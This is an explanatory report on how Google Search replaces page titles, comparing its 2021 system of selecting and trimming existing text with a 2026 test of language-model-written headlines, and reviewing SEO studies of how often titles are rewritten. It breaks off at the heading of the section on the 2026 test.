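# Google's AI-written headlines in Search compared with its earlier title rewriting

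## What a title link is and where its words come from

Google Search lists web pages as short blocks of text, each with a clickable title. Website owners usually write a title for every page, and most of the time Google shows it. For well over a decade, though, Google has replaced some of those titles. Until recently, its software nearly always either used a heading or other existing text, or shortened the owner's title. In March 2026, Google confirmed a test in which a large language model, the kind of AI system that produces the text in chatbots, wrote some of the titles.

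Both methods can produce a bad title. The older one at least used words that somebody had written, even if for another purpose, whereas a language model can title an article with a phrase that nobody at the publication wrote.

### The parts of a search result

Google divides an ordinary result (a "text result", formerly a "plain blue link") into a few standard parts in its illustrated gallery of search-page elements. The attribution identifies the page's source by the site's name, a small icon and the web address. The title link is the clickable title. The snippet is a short description or excerpt. Some results also carry a date, Google's estimate of when the page was published or last changed.

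Google introduced the term "title link" in October 2021 (MacLeod, 2021, *Google publishes new help documents on titles and descriptions in Search*). Older documents, including Google's own, tend to use "page title" both for what the owner wrote and for what Google displayed, which is unhelpful when asking whether the two match.

### One article, four titles

Suppose a local paper, the *Harbour Gazette*, reports a council's decision to close a swimming pool. The example is invented but typical.

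| Title | Where a reader meets it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Title element | In the browser tab, and often in search results | Marsh Lane swimming pool to close in June after council vote \| Harbour Gazette |
| On-page headline | At the top of the article | After 61 years, time for one last length |
| og:title | On social networks, when someone shares the article | Three generations learned to swim here. Now the pool is closing |
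| Title link | On Google's results page | Marsh Lane swimming pool to close in June |

The paper wrote the first three. The title element, also called the title tag, is in the page's HTML. The on-page headline is what visitors read above the story, and web developers usually code it as an H1, the top-level heading. The og:title is part of Open Graph, a set of tags that social networks use to build link previews. Google's software produced the fourth title, in this case by cutting off the end of the title element.

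Real differences are often smaller than this. The title element of Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) has capital letters throughout and ends with the magazine's name, while the og:title has neither and ends with a full stop. (SEO is search engine optimisation, the work of making pages rank well and attract clicks in search.) A story can also have more than four headlines. Indiegraf's *What Makes a Good SEO Headline for News Sites?*, a guide for small news publishers, lists five that a newsroom can set for one story. It leaves out the title link, which no newsroom sets, and adds two others: a headline in the page's structured data (labels in the code that machines read) and the wording of links from the publisher's own home page and menus.

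Google can draw on all of these and more. According to Google's *Influencing your title links in search results*, the company's current help page for site owners, the software uses nine sources:

- the title element
- the main visual title on the page
- heading elements such as the H1
- the og:title
- other large and prominent text
- any other text on the page
- anchor text on the page (the clickable words of a link)
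- the text of links that point to the page
- structured data about the website

Every item on that list is text that already exists, though the page's owner may not have written it. If a site blocks Google's software from reading a page, Google may still list the page because other sites link to it. The title link then has to come from somewhere off the page, such as the words those sites used in their links.

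### Why newsrooms write a separate headline for search

The headline over an article and the headline in search results serve different purposes. *Write headlines that you'd want to read*, NPR's one-page guide for American public radio stations, suggests asking "What would make someone click on or share this story?" when writing the display headline, and "What would people type into Google to find this story?" when writing the search headline. NPR recommends that the display headline be conversational and explain why the story matters, and it allows an occasional pun. It recommends that the search headline be 50 or 60 characters long and contain the keywords.

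Newcastle University's advice on writing for the web cites the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's point that print readers see the headline, photograph and subheadings in a single glance, so the headline can afford to be clever. Online, the headline may appear without any of these. "After 61 years, time for one last length" makes sense above a picture of an old swimming pool, but someone who saw it in a list of ten search results could hardly tell what it was about.

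Newsrooms write both a search title and an on-page headline. The technology news site 9to5Google gives most of its articles a search title that differs from the one on the page (*Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI*). In Search Engine Journal's *How And Why Google Rewrites Your Hard-Earned Headlines*, Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who directs SEO at *The Telegraph*, ranks the title element as the most important headline for search and suggests trying out "clickier" wording in the og:title. He also supposes that his readers, fellow SEO specialists, often hear newsroom colleagues ask why Google's results show the on-page headline instead of the search title.

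### What depends on the title link

Google tells site owners that the title link is often the main thing people use to decide which result to click. Eye-tracking research supports this. In *Sixth graders' evaluation strategies when reading Internet search results*, Hautala, Kiili and colleagues (2018) gave 36 Finnish pupils simulated searches with four results each, and varied whether the title, web address and snippet suited the task. The pupils looked at a result's title first, and were more likely to go on to the snippet if the title was relevant. About one in six relied mainly on titles, and that group picked the wrong result more often. The study tested twelve-year-olds in a laboratory, but the earlier studies it reviews also found that people spend most of their time within a result on the title line.

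Google now often puts an AI Overview, a machine-written summary, above the ordinary results. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still read the links below it, using 36 participants and copies of real Google pages. Participants engaged significantly more with the AI text, but still scanned the links much as people did in older research. The study may overstate interest in the links because the researchers had removed the source links from inside the overviews, so the ordinary results faced less competition for clicks than they would on a live page.

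The wording of a title link is a publisher's best chance of getting a visit from search, and those visits are declining. In a Pew Research Center survey, 63% of American adults said they at least sometimes get news through search engines. Yet Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, a summary of a Reuters Institute report. That figure covers search traffic as a whole and doesn't isolate a single cause, but the decline helps explain why editors care about the wording. Far (2012), writing as a Google analyst, reported that replacement titles could substantially raise the share of searchers who clicked, but gave no numbers.

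### Selection, truncation, generation

From here on, a *rewrite* is any title link whose wording differs from the page's title element. If Google shows the *Gazette*'s on-page headline instead of its title element, that counts as a rewrite, even though the paper wrote the headline.

*Selection* means making a title link from text already on the page or in links to it. For example, Google's software displays the headline "After 61 years, time for one last length" instead of the *Gazette*'s title element. Selection can also combine pieces of text, such as that headline and the paper's name.

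*Truncation*, the mildest kind of rewrite, only cuts words off the start or end of the title, as in "Marsh Lane swimming pool to close in June". Google sets no maximum length for a title element but shortens the title link as needed, usually to fit the width of the screen.

*Generation* means that a language model writes the title link, which may contain wording found nowhere in the source. For the pool story, a model might produce "Marsh Lane Pool: Council Pulls the Plug", a headline that no one at the *Gazette* wrote.

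The wording alone doesn't always show which method produced it. A language model could also return "Marsh Lane swimming pool to close in June", and an outsider couldn't tell that from a plain truncation. But in the 2026 case, Google confirmed to reporters that its test used generative AI.

A *query-dependent title* can change for the same page depending on the query, the words a person types into the search box. For example, someone who searches for "Marsh Lane pool closing" sees the usual title, while someone who searches for "Marsh Lane swimming lesson refund" sees a subheading from the same article, "How to claim back lesson fees". Google's *Create good titles and snippets in Search Results*, a help page from 2018, explains that an owner's title element is fixed before anyone searches, but that once Google has the query, it can often find other text on the page that better explains why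 the result is relevant. Software could produce a query-dependent title by either selection or generation.

Google has used the verb "generate" for its titles since at least 2012, when it selected them from a set of candidates. A Google document about "generating titles" is therefore not evidence that a language model was involved.

### An outline of dates

Google (2021) says it has used text beyond the title element since 2012. In August 2021 it introduced a system that relied more on the text visitors see on a page. Google said titles would generally stop changing with the query, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms Update to Generating Web Page Titles*. AI-written headlines later appeared in Google Discover, the company's feed of recommended articles on phones. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025)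 reported on them on 3 December as a "small UI experiment". About a month later Google was calling them a feature, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search*. In March 2026, The Verge's *Google Search is now using AI to replace headlines* reported that Google had confirmed a "small" and "narrow" test in Search itself. In April Google told Columbia Journalism Review that it had used a language model to generate a headline from the text of a Verge article, and that it had no plans to roll the feature out.

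Google was rewriting titles long before complaints about it became loud in August 2021, and probably slightly before 2012, the date Google itself gives. In November 2011 Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reported that members of a webmasters' forum had been seeing changed titles for some time, and that Google had just listed an improvement to its page titles among its recent updates. Two months later Far described replacement titles as an established part of Search and attributed about half of them to the query.

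People noticed Google's title rewriting in 2021. Search Engine Roundtable reported the change on 17 August, a week before Google confirmed it. On 19 August, Danny Sullivan of Google answered the complaints on Twitter. In the posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected, he wrote that for as long as he could remember, Google had not always used title tags exactly as written. The site agreed in *Google Using AI to Create Title Links on SERP* (2026) that custom title links were not new in 2021, but their frequency was.

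## Choosing a title from existing text, the system of August 2021

### Eight days of guesswork

On 16 August 2021, SEO specialists on Twitter began posting about a "massive" rewriting of titles in Google's results. The next day Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable, asked whether Google was now more often showing headings instead of title elements. "Bug, feature, test?" he wrote, in a tweet that the Content Marketing Institute (2021) later reprinted.

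Most of the new titles were on-page headlines, but Search Engine Journal collected stranger cases. Lily Ray, an SEO director at the marketing agency Amsive Digital, found an article whose title link matched neither its title element nor its H1. The words came from a link to the article elsewhere on the same site. Mayank Parmar reported that Google had put a date in front of an article's title, and he thought the date came from the page's web address. The problem seemed to go away after he reworded the title slightly. Brodie Clark, an SEO consultant in Australia, had an example of a title taken from a different page of the website. He doubted that any single factor explained the changes, and some titles looked to him as if Google was "effectively pulling it out of thin air".

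In *Is Google Showing Different Organic Titles in August 2021?*, Ray (2021) compared results for the same queries between 13 and 21 August, keeping the location and device constant, and sorted the changes into eight kinds. Some replaced the whole title with a heading or with an image's filename or alt text (the description that screen readers speak aloud). Some inserted text, such as the name of a site section in the middle of a title or a number at the front. In others, Google barely changed the wording. It turned the vertical bar before a brand name into a dash, removed the dots from shortened titles, or added a stray superscript that sat next to the headline.

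Titles also got a little shorter. Ray cites data from the rank-tracking service RankRanger showing that the average title length in mobile results fell from 55.6 to 53.9 characters on 17 August. That average includes titles Google left alone, so the ones it changed must have shortened by more on average.

Google confirmed the change on 24 August. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms it changed how it creates titles for search result listings* reports that Google was making more use of visible text, especially the main headline, and had stopped tailoring most titles to the query. In replies collected by Search Engine Roundtable, Danny Sullivan said that the change covered all languages worldwide, and his colleague John Mueller said that it affected only the display of results, not their order. Sullivan also apologised on Twitter, saying that Google would ideally have kept people better informed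 (MacLeod, 2021, *Google changes the way it generates web page titles*).

In a second post on 17 September, Google announced a revision of the system and gave worked examples, which are still the best public account of how the system behaves.

### The raw material

Google (2008) described extracting titles from the page's text when the HTML had none, in cases where "a title on the page is clearly right there, staring at you". It explained that users often ignored results without a proper title. For missing titles, at least, the practice is therefore several years older than Google's own starting date of 2012. The 2021 system extended this to pages that had titles, but whose titles seemed to describe them badly.

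Google's posts and help pages suggest a process with three steps:

1. The software collects the possible wordings for a page.
2. It checks whether the title element describes the page well enough. Usually the answer is yes, and the title element stays.
3. If the answer is no, the software repairs the title element or replaces it with wording from another source.

Google hasn't published the order in which the software does any of this, and it may well score all the wordings at once.

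The nine sources that Google lists today are close to the ones it named in August 2021. One clear addition is the og:title tag. Google's *Latest documentation updates*, a running log of changes to its help pages, dates that addition to 26 August 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Now May Use Your OG Title For Title Links Search Snippets* (2024) also found the new item by comparing the page with its earlier version. Neither establishes when Google's software began to use the tag. Google labels some other edits in the log as changes to the documentation only. This entry has no such label, but it doesn't announce a change in behaviour either.

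The og:title matters more to a newsroom than its place in a long list might suggest. It is often the most conversational headline a paper writes, because it has to attract people scrolling through a feed. In the swimming pool example, a searcher could now see "Three generations learned to swim here. Now the pool is closing", which names neither the pool nor the town.

Google's choice of title isn't permanent. Sullivan said in 2021 that Google reconsiders a title fairly quickly once it sees that the page has changed. It has to revisit the page first, though, and Google now tells site owners to allow a few days to a few weeks.

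### Four faults and their repairs

The examples in the September post are simplified, but Google based them on problems it sees across the "trillions of pages" it lists.

| Fault | Title element | Title link in Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| Half-empty | \| Site Name | Product Name \| Site Name |
| Obsolete | 2020 admissions criteria - University of Awesome | 2021 admissions criteria - University of Awesome |
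| Inaccurate | Giant stuffed animals, teddy bears, polar bears - Site Name | Stuffed animals - Site Name |
| Repeated across part of a site | My so-called amazing TV show | Season 1 - My so-called amazing TV show |

**Half-empty titles** come from templates. A large shop's software generates thousands of titles from a pattern, such as a product name, a vertical bar and the shop's name. When the product name is missing, only the bar and the shop's name remain. Google's software looks for the missing part in the page's headings or other prominent text and puts it where the template would have, a change shops are unlikely to object to.

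**Obsolete titles** occur on pages that an organisation reuses every year. In Google's example, a university has changed the headline on its admissions page to 2021 but has forgotten to update the title element. The software detects the mismatch and shows the year from the headline. The result would be the same whether it replaced only the year or joined the whole headline to the university's name. The example covers only the case where the headline is correct. If the university had updated the title element but not the headline, a rule that always used the headline would show the old year. Google hasn't explained how its software would determine which one is current.

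To detect **inaccurate titles**, the software has to estimate what the whole page is about and whether the title lists more than the page contains. Comparing the title with one heading isn't enough. The toy shop's title element lists particular products, but the stock on the page keeps changing, so a visitor may find no polar bears. Google's example replaces it with a more general title, "Stuffed animals - Site Name". Every word of the new title was already in the title element, so deletion alone could produce it, though Google doesn't specify whether the words came from there or from a heading. That deletion would remove words from the start and middle of the title, whereas truncation only removes words from the end.

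**Repeated titles** are a problem because people can't tell the results apart. Google calls text that recurs on all or nearly all of a site's pages "boilerplate", and text that recurs within one part of a site "micro-boilerplate". Sullivan clarified that ending each distinct title with the company's name doesn't count. In Google's example, a discussion forum has a separate page for each season of a television show, all titled with the show's name alone. The software finds the season number in the large text on each page and adds it to the front of the title, so three identical titles now begin with "Season 1", "Season 2" and "Season 3".

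The August post also described a fix for very long titles. Cutting off the end can remove the useful part, so the software may instead keep what Search Engine Journal quotes Google as calling "the most relevant portion". For example, if the *Harbour Gazette* had started its title element with its own name, a slogan and three section names, cutting off the end could have kept the slogan but removed the mention of the swimming pool. The software might also add a site's name to a title that lacked it.

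In each of these examples the words come from existing text, but the finished title may be new. For the television forum, Google's software joined a season number to a show title and added a hyphen, producing "Season 1 - My so-called amazing TV show". So even under the older system, a searcher could read a title that no person had composed, although people had written its parts.

### Cases Google has added since

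Google's help page now covers several more situations. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Troubleshooting For Title Links & Valid Page Metadata Help Docs* (2022) reported one of them on 10 May 2022, a page whose main heading isn't clear because two or more are equally prominent. Google may then use the first one as the title. The rule is crude, but a site can avoid the problem by making the real headline larger than everything else.

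If a page is in Hindi but its title element is in English, or in Hindi spelled with Latin letters, Google may also show a title that matches the language and script of the main text. In one passage of the help page, Google describes this as choosing a different text, which suggests taking a Hindi heading from the page, but in another it uses the verb "generate". There is no before-and-after example, so outsiders know less about this repair than about the others. Google doesn't describe the software converting a title from one alphabet to another by itself, which could produce text that appears nowhere on the page.

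The other two additions only remove words from titles. Google first documented site names in October 2022, according to its log. If the title element repeats the site name already shown with the result, the software may now drop the name from the title link. This partly reverses what people noticed in 2021, when Google was adding site names to titles. In November 2023 Google also advised airlines and travel sites to keep fares out of their title elements. Fares can change every few minutes, and the software will probably leave them out of the title link anyway.

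### What the list of sources leaves open

All of this supports describing the 2021 system as selecting from existing text, though the support is limited because Google has published the inputs and some of the outputs but not the full method.

One entry on the list, "other text contained in the page", is especially broad. A thousand-word news article contains most of the words needed for a headline about it, so software could pick single words from all over the article, arrange them into a new sentence, and still, strictly speaking, be using text contained in the page. The list alone doesn't rule out this method, although in Google's examples whole phrases move from one place to another.

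The list may also be incomplete. Parmar believed that Google had taken a date from a web address, and Ray reported titles with words from image filenames. Neither web addresses nor filenames are among Google's nine sources. The observers may have misidentified the source of text that also appeared elsewhere on those pages, or the software may have used sources that Google has not named.

In 2024, thousands of pages of documentation for an internal Google programming interface leaked, apparently by accident. heise online's *Accidental look behind the scenes* reported that Google acknowledged the documents were authentic. According to ProMarket, the code dated from March 2024, and the documents gave the names of variables but not the algorithms that use them. In an email printed in MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context*, a Google spokesperson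 warned against drawing conclusions from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information".

One entry in Google's leaked documentation describes a collection of data about "a single title candidate", used to score and select titles in the live product and to train "title models". Another entry describes a list of candidates ordered from best to worst, the first of which is selected. This closely matches the public account, in which Google chooses one title from several existing wordings. The mention of training also suggests that machine learning helped choose titles well before 2026, though ranking existing wordings is a different task from writing new ones.

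The documentation is limited evidence, because it marks some of its own fields as deprecated, and a field that appears in it need not be in use. A ranked list of candidates could also include a title that software wrote. Shaun Anderson, an SEO writer, has published a much longer inventory of what he calls the "Goldmine" scoring system on his site, Hobo Web. It includes a flag named "sourceGeneratedTitle", which he takes to mark a title that Google's systems produced as a last resort. The flag would be important evidence if he is right, but he labels his reading as theory and used generative AI to help write it. *Google Goldmine Search Content Ranking System?* (2025), published by Search Engine Roundtable, repeats his account with the qualifier "supposedly". The flag's name proves little, because Google has used the word "generate" loosely for titles.

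### The argument over the new titles

Google argued that it couldn't show every title element as written, because some pages have none and others have titles that are too long, full of repeated keywords or identical to those of every other page on the site. It said the owners often don't realise that anything is wrong. Google also said that in its tests, searchers preferred the new titles to those of the old system and the new ones were more readable. It gave no figures, so outsiders couldn't judge how large the improvement was or which kinds of page it came from.

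The complaints came from SEO specialists, who, unlike typical site owners, write title elements for a living and were the least likely to leave one half-empty. A system could easily improve the average title across trillions of pages while making professionally written ones worse, and both sides' accounts are consistent with that.

Some of the rewritten titles were wrong. The title link for the White House page about President Joe Biden described him as vice president. Ray credits a colleague at another agency with spotting the error. Biden had held that office earlier, so the words may have come from a true sentence about his career. Google later restored the page's own title.

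Search Engine Journal gathered more examples in the last week of August:

- A business that operates in several states found "AAA Northern California" on the end of its titles, wherever people were searching from. It reported that significantly fewer people clicked on those results.
- A healthcare site's pages about illnesses acquired titles about vaccines, so that "Flu" became "Flu Vaccinations". Jenny Hearn, who reported it on behalf of the site, considered this a serious problem for medical content.
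- Jennifer Slegg noticed far more titles without capital letters. In one case *Search Engine Journal* checked the page's code and couldn't find the odd mixture of capitals and small letters anywhere in it.

The last of these was trivial for readers, but it shows that the software altered text as well as copying it. Ray later told Search Engine Land that Google had also shortened some headlines in ways that changed their meaning, and that quotation marks or dashes seemed to make some titles break off early.

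The effect of the changes on traffic is harder to establish. On 25 August Ray posted figures for one section of a shopping site where headings had replaced the title elements. Clicks had fallen by more than 60,000 in a week, while the pages' average position in the results had stayed the same. *Search Engine Journal* thought it "easy" to conclude that the rewritten titles had lost the site its traffic, but Ray allowed that part of the fall might reflect fewer searches. The figures also came from only one section of one site, with no similar pages left unchanged for comparison. Colt Sliva, an engineer at the SEO agency iPullRank, saw no real effect on the share of people who clicked when Google changed 5% of the titles of one of his largest shopping clients.

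Other critics objected to more than the accuracy of the new titles. Pharmaceutical companies put their public wording through a long approval process, but Google assembled its titles after that process was over. Kristine Schachinger, an SEO consultant, objected that Google was removing and moving brand names and taking key terms out of good titles. "Let us opt out," she wrote in a tweet quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google explains why it made the title change to the search results*. Google offered no such option, though Sullivan had some sympathy with the request, having once argued publicly for a tag that would let owners declare they were "really really sure" about a title.

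After the September revision, Google kept the title element around 87% of the time, up from about 80%, and credited the change to feedback. It also conceded that its title system wasn't perfect. Pete Meyers of the SEO software company Moz had asked for a more cautious approach and clearer reasons the day before, and he thanked Google for both. Others weren't satisfied, because they were complaining about changes to good titles and the examples in Google's post were of bad ones.

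The specialists interviewed for Search Engine Land's *Navigating Google's title changes*, a look back later that year, agreed that the worst had passed. Clark estimated that the bad period lasted about a month. When he checked Search Engine Land's own articles, he found that Google was mostly adding the site's name or changing a vertical bar to a hyphen. Google had cut a whole section from the middle of some long titles. It had only occasionally discarded a title element altogether, and in the example he gave, it used the article's own H1 instead.

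## How often Google rewrote titles, and what counts as a rewrite

Google said in September 2021 that it used title elements about 87% of the time, but outsiders measured much more rewriting. Between August 2021 and early 2022, several SEO companies compared title elements with title links, and most found that Google had changed around 60%. A 2025 study put the share at 76%. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

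### A title that loses only its site name

The reported rate of rewriting depends on whether removing part of a title counts as a rewrite. Suppose the *Harbour Gazette* gives an article the title element "Marsh Lane swimming pool to close in June after council vote | Harbour Gazette", and Google shows it without the paper's name. A researcher whose software checks whether the two texts match would count this as a rewrite. Google could count it as using the title element, because every word it displayed came from there. If Google did this to 100 of the paper's articles, the researcher could correctly report that Google rewrote every title, and Google could correctly report that it used every title element.

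Google removes site names from real sites' titles in the same way. Search Engine Journal's *Google Answers If Matching How It Rewrites Titles Is A Good Idea* describes a complaint that Google was shortening titles like "What is SEO and how does it work? | Site name" to just the question. The person asked whether to stop including the name. John Mueller of Google advised keeping it, partly because it helps Google confirm the site name it shows above the title.

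Google's wording allows this reading but doesn't confirm it. In an August 2021 passage quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Google wrote that "content from HTML title tags" was the source of its titles more than 80% of the time. A shortened title fits that description. In September it wrote simply that title elements were "used around 87% of the time". Google didn't explain in either post whether a title still counts as used after being shortened, reordered or joined to something else.

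Outsiders often can't tell from the page, either, whether Google used the title element. If the *Gazette*'s on-page headline were also "Marsh Lane swimming pool to close in June after council vote", Google could have produced the same title link by trimming the title element or by copying the headline. Google would presumably count only the trimmed version as using the title element.

### What the outside studies counted

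In most of the studies, researchers take a list of search terms, record the title links Google shows, fetch the pages and compare the two sets of titles.

For Moz's *9.5 Ways Google Rewrites Your Title Tags* (2021), Pete Meyers collected the first page of desktop results for 10,000 search terms on 25 August 2021, the day after Google confirmed its new system. He obtained 57,832 title elements and counted 33,733 rewrites (58%).

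Five days later, Mordy Oberstein of Semrush, another SEO software company, posted early figures, which Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Semrush* (2021). For about 3,000 search terms, 56% of title links didn't match the title element. Oberstein later published newer Semrush data in Wix's *Why is Google rewriting so many titles in the search results?* (2022). On desktop, the mismatch rate had risen to 61% in October 2021 and 65% in January 2022, when it was 62% on phones.

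Cyrus Shepard looked up 80,959 pages for Zyppy's *Google Rewrites 61% of Page Title Tags [SEO Study]*. He used Google's "site:" command, which restricts a search to a given address, so his 61.6% rewrite rate doesn't reflect ordinary searches. He thought the true rate was probably higher, because Google might show other titles for other queries. Moz's data suggests that the query made little difference at the time. Only 96 of its 71,603 web addresses appeared with more than one title, and the variants that Meyers rechecked from a single location disappeared.

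The largest exact-match comparison, Hall's *How Often Google Rewrites Our Title Tags* for the marketing agency Portent, examined 1,469,373 web addresses, taking up to 100 results for each of more than 32,000 search terms. Hall counted a rewrite whenever the title Google showed didn't match the page's title tag, and found that Google rewrote 63% of titles. SEO consultant John McAlpin repeated the exercise in the first quarter of 2025 and reports in *How Often Does Google Change Title Tags and Why?* (2025) that Google changed 18,924 of 24,886 titles, or 76%.

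Two other studies left out some small changes. Pecánek's (2021) study for the SEO software company Ahrefs, *6 Important Insights About Title Tags (953,276 Pages Studied)*, counted differences in punctuation and added brand names as matches, and found that Google rewrote only 33.4% of titles. seoClarity's *Worried about Google rewriting your titles?* excluded titles that Google had only cut short with an ellipsis, and still found a rate of about 65%.

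| Study | When | Sample | What counted as a rewrite | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moz | August 2021 | 57,832 titles from first-page results | Any change, including truncation | 58% |
| Semrush, in Search Engine Roundtable | August 2021 | Results for about 3,000 search terms | Any mismatch | 56% |
| Pecánek, for Ahrefs | Published November 2021 | 953,276 pages in the top 10 | Changes beyond punctuation and added brand names | 33.4% |
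| Semrush, in Wix | January 2022 | Size not given | Any mismatch | 65% desktop, 62% mobile |
| Zyppy | First quarter of 2022 | 80,959 titles on 2,370 sites | Any change, including minor ones | 61.6% |
| Hall, for Portent | Undated, later than Zyppy | 1,469,373 web addresses | Any mismatch | 63%, including 9 points of simple truncation |
| seoClarity | Unclear | 5 million web addresses in the top 5 | Any change except simple truncation with an ellipsis | About 65% |
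| McAlpin | First quarter of 2025 | 24,886 results | Any change, including a lost site name | 76% |

The seoClarity study is hard to date because it describes rewrites "since September" but gives 22 August 2021 as the date of its data.

Moz also published a case study in March 2022, and SEOQuantum's *Titlegate* (2023) attributes a rewrite rate of 83% to it without giving the sample or the definition. That rate is far above the 58% Meyers found in August, and only the 58% fits Shepard's remark that his 61.6% agreed with an earlier Meyers study. SEOQuantum also misreports Google's 87% figure as the share of displayed titles that matched a title element, an H1 or an H2, when Google was referring to title elements alone.

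### Small changes and large ones

Meyers's 58% includes titles that Google only shortened. He warned that "rewrite" is "a tricky word" because it implies a meaningful difference between the two versions. More than 13,000 of his titles were wider than the 600 pixels that Google allowed on a desktop screen, and Google cut over 7,000 titles short and added an ellipsis, as it had done since at least 2011. Without those 7,000, Moz's rate drops to about 46%.

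Hall counted simple truncation in 9% of all titles, or about one in seven rewrites. The rate was 12% on desktop and 6% on phones, where longer titles tended to appear in full. He looked for title links that appeared whole inside the title element, so he probably missed some titles that Google had shortened before putting the brand name back on the end.

Many of the other changes were also slight. In Semrush's later data, about 40% of rewrites matched at least 80% of the title element. Zyppy found that Google removed or replaced the vertical bar in 41% of titles that used one as a separator, often substituting a dash. Swapping a bar for a dash changes no words, but an exact comparison counts it the same as a completely new headline.

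Counting only larger changes gives much lower rates. Pecánek's 33.4% is the best-documented example, and he wrote that requiring perfect matches would have produced a much higher figure. SEOQuantum reports that Alexis Rylko, a French SEO specialist who counted only major rewrites, found a rate of 40%. The seoClarity result fits this pattern less well, since it was still 65% excluding ordinary truncation. But that count included minor edits, such as shortening "Home | Volvo Group" to "Volvo Group" or removing a picture of a pair of glasses from an optician's title.

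Even 33.4% is well above the 13% or so that Google's figure implies. Different definitions of a rewrite may explain some of the remaining gap. Pecánek counted a title as unchanged only if its words stayed in the same order, and he suggested that Google might not require this. It is also unclear how Ahrefs would have treated the swimming pool story. Pecánek wrote that he allowed brand names to be added, but didn't mention removals. Hall understood the Ahrefs rule to allow differences of up to five characters, and dropping the *Gazette*'s name and the bar before it removes 18 characters.

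The mix of pages differs too. SEO companies study the results for search terms that they or their clients track, while Google didn't specify which results its percentage covered. The disagreement is probably larger than the published figures suggest, because Google's 13% presumably includes pages with no title element, which the outside studies generally left out. Pecánek found that 7.4% of pages in the top 10 had no title element. If Google's results contained a similar share, these pages would make up more than half of its 13%.

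Google reported using title elements more often after its September revision, but Semrush found that exact matches became less common between August and January. One possible explanation is that Google may have been replacing fewer titles outright while making more small edits, which would raise both Google's figure and the rewrite rate that outsiders measured. Semrush's data on headings is consistent with this. The share of rewrites that used the page's H1 fell from 76% in August to 55.5% in October, and to under half in January. Combined with the overall rewrite rates, this means title links taken from an H1 fell from roughly 43% of all titles to less than a third. This estimate is rough because the August samples were small and many H1s closely resembled the title elements they replaced.

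Pecánek found better evidence that the August 2021 change itself increased rewriting. Among pages whose title elements stayed the same between June and September, Google became 33% more likely to rewrite the title. For titles over 600 pixels wide, the rewrite rate rose from 29.45% to 46.12%.

Oberstein's first post reported that, in a sample of 2,000 web addresses, the number of results showing the title element had fallen by an average of 77% since late July. This is the most dramatic of the early statistics and the least useful. It can't describe the same results as his 44% match rate, because a 77% fall that ended at 44% would have had to start at 191%. Wix's article later reported this as a 77% increase in titles that differed from the title element, which is a different quantity.

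### From 61% to 76%

In a shorter version of the study, Search Engine Land's *Google changed 76% of title tags in Q1 2025*, McAlpin called his result a "25% increase" on Shepard's in two years. That increase is relative; the rate rose 15 percentage points, from 61% to 76%. The interval was also closer to three years. McAlpin dates Zyppy's study to 2023, probably because Zyppy updated the article that June, but Shepard collected the data in the first quarter of 2022.

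McAlpin acknowledged that he had used a different dataset and method, but thought the comparison was still valid. There is good reason to be more cautious, because Google began showing site names on their own line between the two studies. The change came to phones in October 2022 and to desktop computers in March or April 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Search rolls out site name updates and workarounds*. In the last week of March 2023, the makers of Screaming Frog, a program that SEO specialists use to scan websites, noticed fewer brand names at the end of title links. Search Engine Roundtable saw the same in results from Nike and American Airlines, and Mueller suggested that it was a side effect of the new site-name line.

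By 2025, removing the brand name had become the most common change in McAlpin's data. Google did this in 63% of the titles it changed, or about 48% of all the titles he examined. A typical example is "High-protein diets: Are they safe? - Mayo Clinic", which lost only the clinic's name. The name would still have appeared on the result, one line above the title.

McAlpin doesn't report how many titles lost only the brand name. His categories add up to slightly more than 100%, so some titles must have changed in more than one way. If every brand removal had left the rest of the title unchanged, as Mayo Clinic's did, Google would have altered only 28% of titles in any other way. The true figure is between 28% and 76%, so substantial rewriting could have either fallen or risen since 2022.

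The two versions of the study also differ in scope. McAlpin wrote on his own site that he had analysed the first 50 pages of results for each of thousands of search terms, but in his *Search Engine Land* article he wrote that he had analysed only the top 20 results. The shorter range fits his totals better. Fifty pages would normally contain about 500 results, so 24,886 results would cover only about 50 search terms. At 20 results per term, they would cover about 1,240 terms, or more if he removed duplicates.

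His figures for how much of each title Google kept are harder to reconcile. Both versions state that changed titles kept 35% of their original wording. But a table on his site, which groups the results by how often people search for each term, gives averages of 59% to 62%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 76%, which follows directly from his counts, but it makes the study a poor guide to how heavily Google edits titles.

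### What nobody has counted

When Google confirmed its test of AI-written titles in March 2026, Search Engine Journal included the 61% and 76% figures in its coverage. It called McAlpin's work a follow-up to Zyppy's, though a different person had done it with a different method. The article distinguished the older rewrites from the AI test, but a reader who remembers only the percentages could easily conclude that AI was already writing three-quarters of Google's titles.

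The 76% measures how often the wording changed. McAlpin compared title elements with title links and gave no figures for where the new words came from. In two of his examples, "A Guide to Protein Supplement Uses and Benefits" became "Should You Take Protein Supplements?", and "Our Products" became "Organic Protein Powder - Plant-Based Formula". Google could have taken either replacement from a heading on the page or the text of a link to it, although both look newly written.

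In the Ahrefs study, Pecánek traced the new wording to the H1 in 50.76% of rewrites, to the H2 (a heading one level down) in 2.02%, and to a combination of the two in 1.31%. That left almost 46% without an identified source. He hypothesized from a few examples that Google might often have joined several pieces of the page together. Meyers also found a recipe whose expanded title appeared in none of the page's major elements. The phrase may have been somewhere less prominent, or in a link from another site. Neither study shows that a language model wrote any of these titles.

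Oberstein made a bolder argument in 2022, that copying H1s was only a first stage and Google wanted to find out whether it could rewrite content itself. The 2026 test makes his theory look more prescient. But his evidence was that Google was using H1s less often, which would also have happened if Google had been making more small edits to title elements.

Counting generated titles would require a different kind of study, in which researchers searched the whole page, and the links leading to it, for the wording of each title link. They would still miss titles in which a language model happened to repeat an existing phrase. For the 2026 test, they would also need to know which results were part of it. Google hasn't disclosed how many searches or pages the test covered, and described it to Columbia Journalism Review only as "a small experiment". The known examples come from people who happened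 to notice them, including several members of The Verge's staff over a period of months.

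## Writing a new title with a language model, the test of March 2026

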